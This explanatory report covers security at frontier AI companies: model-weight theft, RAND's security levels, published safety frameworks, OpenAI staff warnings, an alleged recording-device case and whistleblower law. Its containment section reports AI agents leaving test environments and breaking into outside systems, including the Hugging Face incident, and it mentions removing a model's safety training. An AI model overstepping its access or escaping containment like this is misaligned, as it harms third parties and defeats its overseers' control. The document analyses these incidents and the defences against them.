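# How whistleblowers and outside experts influence security at frontier AI companies

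## What must frontier AI companies secure, and what have they promised?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their best models can write software, find flaws in other people's software and help with laboratory biology. Some of the companies warn that the same abilities could help an attacker cause mass harm. All five have published policies on how they will guard their most capable systems, but almost nobody outside the companies can check whether they follow them. Most public knowledge of their security comes from the companies themselves. The rest comes from people who raise concerns: current and former employees, security researchers, invited evaluators and critics of published policy. Only the current and former employees are whistleblowers in the strict sense of workers who disclose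 suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it.

### Weights, research secrets and containment

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. They also need the model's architecture, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

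A company that serves its model over the internet can filter answers and close accounts. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it on other machines without those controls. Refusals trained into the model give little protection either. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, said his research group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

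A company cannot take back stolen model weights, because the file can be copied perfectly and the company cannot shut down a copy on a machine it does not control. By early 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The defender's one natural advantage is file size. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a company can watch for a transfer that large or throttle it.

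Research secrets, the techniques and know-how that get a better model out of the same chips and data, have no such bulk. Another RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of ideas and could apply all of them would need about an eighth of the computing power for the same result.

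Such an idea may fit in a few sentences, and it can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or an employee who changes jobs. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence methods, such as recruiting or coaxing people, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know the whole and fewer machines store it. At the highest levels of protection, a company might also restrict its researchers' travel and communication. These measures make it harder for staff to raise warnings internally. A worker who sees only one compartment is badly placed to judge whether the whole is safe, and communication rules meant to stop spies may also keep critics from speaking.

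Containment means keeping experimental agents, which are models that take actions on computers by themselves, inside the environment where their developer tests them. The security threat in this case may be the model itself. Models used inside a company can also be more dangerous than the versions it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, lists several kinds of these more dangerous models, including ones without safeguards and ones that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. An attacker who took control of one would have a capable tool already inside the company's outer defences.

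Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three containment failures, which the company reported on 30 July 2026. In each, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards in an outside evaluator's test environment. Someone had left an internet connection open by mistake, but the models' instructions said there was none. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a human.

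People outside a test may learn that an AI agent entered their systems only if the developer looks for the intrusion and tells them. Anthropic looked for such intrusions after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's servers.

### RAND's five security levels

The protection a company needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and described a matching security level (SL) for each class. These levels cover theft of model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a parallel scale for research secrets.

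| Level | Attacker it should stop | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attempts | The basic protections most companies have |
| SL2 | Opportunists | Ransomware, mass phishing |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Lapsus$, the group that broke into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022 |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations | A capable state for which the company is a low-priority target |
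| SL5 | The best such organisations in their top-priority operations | A leading state determined to get these particular weights |

The illustrations follow Ladish. An insider is someone with legitimate access to the organisation's systems. RAND hedges its definitions, describing an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers and an SL5 system as one that a company could plausibly claim thwarts most of its attackers' operations.

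*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the most recent public estimate, that security at frontier companies is broadly equivalent to SL3. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. If both are right, security improved by perhaps half a level in two years. But neither estimate is based on an audit, and each groups together companies that may differ a good deal.

The evidence since then is mixed. The essay cites a breach reported in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Access to a model is less serious than possession of its weights, but a company at SL3 should make this kind of entry difficult. The essay also credits Anthropic with one measure from the SL4 list, a control that lets only approved software run. Anthropic also describes a hardening drive, begun that April, in which it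 moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams met their targets by early summer, so the estimate may already be somewhat out of date for Anthropic.

SL5 is much further off. Ladish understood from RAND's work that the necessary research might take up to five years, and he guessed that the cost could reach a third of an AI company's budget. If only one company spent that much, it would fall behind its rivals.

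### Safety frameworks and their current wording

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version set required safeguards for different levels of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. These frameworks began as voluntary promises and later served as a foundation for legal requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

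Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and OpenAI (2026) calls it "the foundation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers what Californian and European rules require. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by the end of 2025, but the main disputes of 2025 and 2026 are about what Anthropic and OpenAI promised. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that Anthropic (2026) keeps alongside it, and OpenAI's two frameworks. Its information on OpenAI's agents comes from a trade-press report, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

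| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Keep the protections of its earlier ASL-3 standard and "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" | "encryption (at rest and in transit), continuous monitoring, and access controls" |
| More dangerous models | Recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to the whole industry, but "cannot commit" to its recommendations unilaterally | No deployment at "High" capability until risks are "sufficiently minimized"; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
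| Experimental agents | Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats, by 1 January 2027 | Tighter sandboxing, network access and permissions across research systems |
| Outside checks | A third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year; external review of some risk reports | "independent assessments validate effectiveness" |

OpenAI lists types of control without naming the attacker they should defeat. Anthropic names a standard, SL4, but declines to commit to it, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Instead, it sets public goals that it explicitly distinguishes from hard commitments. The largest one for security is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Yet Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work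 of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before that deadline, and this is one of the thresholds at which it recommends SL4 to everyone.

Critics say OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lacks detail at the highest risk levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when the April 2025 version appeared, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details of extra security for high-risk internal models "either vague or missing entirely". eWeek reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing.

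### Why outsiders can verify so little

Companies have good reason for some of this secrecy. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) published an outline of planned controls that included fake model weights as bait to reveal intruders, which works only if intruders don't know where the bait is. The company says it kept the whole outline general to avoid compromising its defences, and it redacts the roadmap for similar reasons. RAND accepts that companies hold information they cannot responsibly share, but adds that when they withhold it, one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company.

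The other difficulty is that the company holds the evidence, including access logs, test transcripts and audit findings, and decides what to release. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of a goal to prototype a research environment under extreme security. It added that it had not focused on matching physical controls, and it had earlier moved the deadline from May to September, according to its update log. The policy's critics might not have expected this much candour, but outsiders still cannot judge whether "broadly achieved" is fair. A lack of reported breaches would prove little either. Ladish argues from leaked American intelligence files that most state attacks go undetected, so the company itself may not know whether it has been breached.

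Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report when the report covers models able to automate AI research and the public version omits information important to judging the risk. The company's chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers over the company, decides whether the omissions are that serious. The Trust can also request a review itself. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and Anthropic writes that staff who see it will be "in a position to raise concerns" if the public version hides too much. The policy thus depends on insiders being willing to object. The central records that Anthropic is building to catch insider threats could make that harder, because they would also record an employee collecting documents for a regulator.

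### The routes a concern can take

OpenAI says the ways it may learn of a safety incident include employee escalation, user feedback, and notification from regulators or the press. Other routes differ in who can use them and what people can prove through them, and the people with the best evidence of a problem usually risk the most by reporting it.

- Manager or internal reporting channel: current staff, with first-hand knowledge and documents that need not leave the company. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and offers more than one recipient.
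- Board: mostly staff whose managers have not acted or are themselves the problem, with the same internal evidence put before people who can overrule executives.
- Regulator: current and former staff, and sometimes outsiders, with testimony and records that an authority may have the power to test by demanding more.
- Reporter: anyone, with documents or accounts that readers often cannot inspect and whose source may stay anonymous.
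- Public letter: staff, former staff or outside experts, with their names and reputations more than with documents.
- Flaw report: security researchers, with a demonstration of one specific weakness that the company can reproduce. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure they report it privately and publish after a fix or a deadline.
- Invited review: a third-party assessor, with test results and confidential records, within limits that the company largely sets.
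- Critique of published policy: anyone who can read it, with the company's own words set against its earlier words or its known conduct. Anthropic clarified two passages of its policy in April 2026 after readers pointed them out, though by its own account neither edit changed much.

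## What did OpenAI staff warn about inside the company?

OpenAI's staff have taken security concerns to executives, to the board and, when neither satisfied them, to reporters. They raised the earliest concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and the latest in the months before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Most became public only after something had gone wrong, usually through anonymous sources.

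### Aschenbrenner's memo and the forum intrusion

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to train and supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer judge. In an internal memo, he argued that the company had to do more to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially those of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He gave his account that June in a long interview on the Dwarkesh Patel Podcast, which the blogger thezvi summarised claim by claim in *OpenAI #8*.

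According to this account, management did not respond to the memo. After a major security incident, Aschenbrenner shared it with the board. Human resources gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before his dismissal, company interviewers questioned him about his views on security and his team's loyalty. They also asked about his conduct in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. Aschenbrenner had not signed it. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, he heard that the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

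OpenAI's main stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing what he regarded as confidential. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027 or 2028, meaning AI that is generally as capable as people. He answered that this was already his team's public mission. OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming about who received the document and had discussed policy with outsiders in ways it disliked.

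If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the memo made the punishment worse, but OpenAI also had another complaint, for which it might otherwise have given him a warning. thezvi thinks the leak was at best a pretext, which is a fair suspicion if the document really contained nothing secret. But outsiders haven't seen the document, the memo or the written warning. Aschenbrenner gave up equity worth close to a million dollars by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which is good evidence that he wanted to be free to speak but weaker evidence that his account is complete.

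In July 2024, The New York Times reported, citing two anonymous sources, that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that spring, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. In the same article, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure.

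She also said that OpenAI had dealt with the intrusion, and told the board about it, before he joined. The newspaper took the intrusion to be the incident he had alluded to in the interview, but by his account that incident happened after he had joined and written the memo. Either there was a second incident that nobody has described publicly, or someone has the order of events wrong.

The forum theft fits the kind of loss he feared, since a staff discussion forum is full of research secrets. Executives judged the harm largely by the kind of data taken and who the hacker seemed to be. A security team worried about foreign states would also ask whether a more capable attacker could have gotten in the same way.

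Aschenbrenner has not published the memo, but he set out similar views in Situational Awareness, an essay he released in June 2024. He wrote that thousands of people across the leading AI companies had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or internal barriers, and that the companies kept material on outside software services that were easy to hack. He thought only dozens of people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. To show that such secrecy was practical, he pointed to quantitative trading firms, which mostly keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. His criticism covered the whole industry. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of the companies, had placed itself at the bottom of its own security scale.

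Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told The New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to put more time and resources into guarding against AI's risks. According to his remarks, which thezvi reproduces, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo was concerned more about safety in general than about theft.

### Emails about the monitoring of tests

The best-documented complaint concerns containment. Some months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added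 no security measures. In the incident that followed, its models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

The reporters had seen messages in which the employees set out their worry, according to the text that Business Standard reprinted. Such messages are better evidence than recollections because they show who wrote to whom and when, and nobody can sharpen their wording later. The claim that OpenAI then changed nothing has weaker support, because it depends on the word of employees who might not have known of every measure the company took.

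The emails remain unpublished, so readers cannot check whether the executives gave other reasons, such as safeguards they considered adequate, or whether colleagues who knew the tests disagreed with the two employees. The word "ignored" in the headline is also slightly imprecise, since the newspaper reports that the executives replied and prioritized the release date. If the report is accurate, that is arguably more serious than not reading the emails, because it means they considered the risk and accepted it.

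OpenAI's side is hard to reconstruct from the coverage. According to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times added to its reprint, the company said it was committed to safety and that it acted promptly on reported issues. Even if the summary is accurate, that does not answer the specific charge about the tests.

Better monitoring might have prevented the incident, depending on what kind the employees had in mind. A system that blocks a model's actions as they happen could have stopped the break-in, while one that only records them for later review would have revealed it sooner. Anthropic's experience gives the employees some support, because the classifier it added after its own containment failures is a form of monitoring. Those failures also mean that OpenAI was not unusual in having the weakness, although Anthropic has not reported turning down staff warnings.

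### Access to code and research

Five unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with the company's top leaders and board since before ChatGPT. Some of the staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Reuters published the report on 4 November 2026, and AsiaOne carried it as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

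Staff complained that too many people could see too much sensitive information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, so anyone with access to the code could also see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack, a messaging service. Staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily.

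The problem has become more serious as AI has improved. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, who would have needed a long time to find anything of value, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that the company is among the most targeted in the world and invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

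Much of the complaint and much of the reply can both be true. OpenAI does not seem to deny that many staff could read about projects other than their own, but it does deny that they could read the most valuable material. Keeping the weights elsewhere protects a finished model against theft, but it does little to protect the research ideas that Aschenbrenner worried about. To judge between the two sides, an outsider would need to know what the monorepo held and who could open it at a given date. The sources described some things in the past tense, so they may partly be criticising a company that has since changed.

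Other evidence supports the staff on one point, that an outsider could reach OpenAI's monorepo. In September 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron went from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the monorepo in under 72 hours, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). They got in through an employee's compromised account and stopped before reading any source code. Their work doesn't show how much damage a thief could have done there.

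A single repository also has advantages. Engineers and coding agents can work across all of it, and the staff who complained about wide access may have noticed the problem because they had such access themselves.

Five sources are stronger evidence than one, but they may not be independent. Former colleagues talk to one another, and several may be repeating the same well-known grievance. Aschenbrenner's essay made much the same complaint two years earlier, which makes it less likely that the sources invented it after the recent incidents, though some of them may have read the essay. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, criticised the industry under his own name, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His post supports what the sources said about motive, but it is an opinion about AI companies in general rather than an account of a particular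 lapse.

Reuters also reported, citing two people, that OpenAI had begun to change its approach to security. One of them said that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

### The recording device

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier and encrypted its contents. FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, but he has not stood trial.

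Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met, and used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build and encrypt a recorder (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Reuters reports that, according to a court filing, he also used a staff AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If this is right, the case supports the complaint about open access fairly directly, since an engineer with no authority to attend these meetings could look up when and where they took place.

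Other parts of the case reflect well on OpenAI. A specialist team found the recorder during a sweep, and the company called the FBI. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. By mid-October, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked. Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI's recent actions showed that its security programme was working.

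Alfozan allegedly entered the room again on 5 October and looked behind the television, which Forlini sees as a continued breakdown. Around the same day, he allegedly left a bag containing his identification and a second recorder in another room. OpenAI says that between 30 September and 9 October it suspended his network access, restricted his access to parts of the office and put him on leave. It has not said on which day each step took effect, so the 5 October visit may have been a lapse or may have come before the restrictions. Either way, the camera footage gave investigators some of their best evidence. OpenAI coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

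It is much less clear whether Alfozan was spying for anyone. US officials presented the arrest as a defence of American technology against foreign threats. A judge first ordered him held without bail after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Reuters reported that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, which would make him a job candidate as well as a possible source of secrets. Prosecutors also said he had planned to fly to Riyadh on 12 October on a one-way ticket that the Saudi government had booked.

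On 24 November the same judge, Alex Tse, ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors filed a motion the next day to return him to custody, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that they were due to argue the motion on 3 December.

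Reuters opened its report with former employees who were not surprised by the recorder. But the warnings it then described were mostly about code and documents, and strict repository controls would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room. The case does support the general claim, which OpenAI accepts, that the company is a target for insiders.

### Warnings in hindsight

A warning looks more impressive once something has gone wrong. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that Chinese spies could penetrate AI companies by bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. This looks prescient now that a recorder has been found in a USB port. But in the same passage, Andreessen assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night, which nobody has shown.

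Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that within 12 to 24 months, "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP". That period has ended without public proof that he was right, but the forecast is hard to judge because a theft could have gone undetected.

Outsiders also don't know how many warnings OpenAI's executives receive. Suppose, to invent some figures, that they get fifty a year and that one is followed by a serious incident. Newspaper readers would learn about that one and think the executives were careless to dismiss it. But when the warnings arrived, each had a 2 per cent chance of coming true, and executives who delayed a release for every one would release very little.

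That does not justify ignoring the warnings. If an incident would do as much harm as a hundred week-long delays, a week's delay that prevents it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the incident is above 1 per cent. In this example, the executive should have acted on all fifty warnings, or at least found a quicker way to check them, even though 49 would have been false alarms.

The two employees' emails are stronger evidence than most of the record because they wrote them before the incident and named a weakness in the part of OpenAI's work where the failure later occurred. The executives replied that the test had to go ahead to meet a release date, which is a poor answer to a question about monitoring, whether or not a model later escapes. The answer would be better if they also explained why they thought the existing monitoring was enough, but only the full emails could show whether they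 did.

The public record could also make OpenAI look better or worse than it is. Employees whose managers fixed a problem have little reason to call a reporter, so successful warnings mostly stay private. Concerns also stay private when people decide that speaking up is not worth the risk. If Aschenbrenner did receive an official warning for writing to the board, colleagues who heard about it had good reason not to raise their own concerns.

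## What may AI company staff disclose, and what protects them?

Before reporting a security problem, an AI company employee has to check what they have signed and whether any law overrides it. New rules that took effect in California and the European Union in 2026 give some staff much better protection than Aschenbrenner had when he wrote to OpenAI's board. The rules also have large gaps, and the people they leave unprotected are often well placed to notice a problem.

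### Exit papers and vested equity

Most technology companies make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and contains no secrets. A former engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement may say in public that the company's security is poor, but may not describe the weakness. If they have also signed a non-disparagement agreement, they may not criticise the company's security at all.

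In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting at risk equity worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

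Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published corporate documents with his signature that gave the company the power to do so. Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from the agreements, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would not cancel their equity.

This power could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it. Someone who had $2 million at stake and saw a 5 per cent chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $100,000 from making one critical remark. And because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no criticism or because they had promised not to voice it.

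Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a promise to its RSP that such clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

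OpenAI's contracts also led whistleblowers to complain to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, The Washington Post reported in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports to the regulator about possible violations of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The complaint was therefore about whether staff could speak to the government, and a ruling in their favour would not have required OpenAI to improve its security. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

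### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Six signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
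2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories thought existing whistleblower law was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, in June 2024 neither California nor the EU had rules in force on how frontier developers should guard their model weights, so an employee who reported weak protection would usually have been reporting something legal.

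The fourth principle is the most contentious because it covers confidential material. The signatories accepted that people should reveal no more than necessary, and that they should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Saunders, one of the signatories, also distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In the case of the OpenAI emails about the monitoring of tests, an employee could reveal that executives had put a release date first without revealing how to build the model. The distinction is less useful for security weaknesses, because the details that prove a weakness may also help someone exploit it.

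OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing rules, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. Anthropic described parts of its reporting channel in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other companies may have published their full policies since then. Staff can show a published policy to a lawyer without breaching confidentiality, and outsiders can compare it with the law.

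### The law in December 2026

Of the main rules in the table, only California's SB 53 and the federal bill have whistleblower provisions written specifically for AI companies.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they may report | Who may receive it | What follows retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate | Court orders against the employer and legal fees, on top of remedies under other laws |
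| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected breaches of law | Government agencies, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Suspected breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
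| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive, together since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and managers | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels, national authorities and the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases | Interim relief and compensation; the employer must prove it had another reason |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act, 2016 | Any individual | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | No remedy for dismissal, only immunity from trade-secret claims |
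| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in August 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or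 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law's own duties, and this ground has no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues leave it out when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above that threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. An employee can therefore report a broken security promise without having to argue that it could cause a catastrophe.

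These large developers must also offer covered staff an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who reports a concern a monthly update. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. These duties cover much of the Right to Warn letter's second principle, but they do not include an independent expert body to receive concerns. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praises the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights but judges the law inadequate overall.

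The rules on proof are fairly favorable to employees. An employee who sues must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee can therefore win even if the company also had a real complaint about them. This would have mattered to Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI also accused of a leak.

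A dismissal in January 2026 shows what these rules leave out. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof would help in such a dispute only if she were a covered employee and her concerns qualified. Her concerns would probably not meet the law's definition of catastrophe.

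#### Europe

The EU extends a general whistleblower law to AI. *Article 87* of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers far more people than SB 53, and it permits public disclosure if official channels have failed to act or if the person has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

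The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it. They may send documents and stay anonymous. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page mentions a secure inbox.

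People who are allowed to send a report may not be protected against dismissal. The tool was available for about eight months before the Directive applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Directive has applied to them since August 2026, but it works through national laws, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, an explanatory website, warns that some member states may lag. An engineer in San Francisco can probably send a report too, but if their employer then fires them, they will probably have to rely on American law.

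#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its original text included a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. The 2026 amendment removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

This change affects staff less because New York already has a broad whistleblower law. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. The change may matter more to the officers and subcontractors whom the removed section named.

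#### Federal law

US whistleblower protections for private-company staff are spread across statutes on particular subjects, such as securities fraud, and most AI safety concerns fall outside them. The trade-secret immunity in the table protects people against trade-secret claims but does not stop an employer from firing them. It covers only disclosures about suspected breaches of law and does not excuse anyone who breaks into files to collect evidence.

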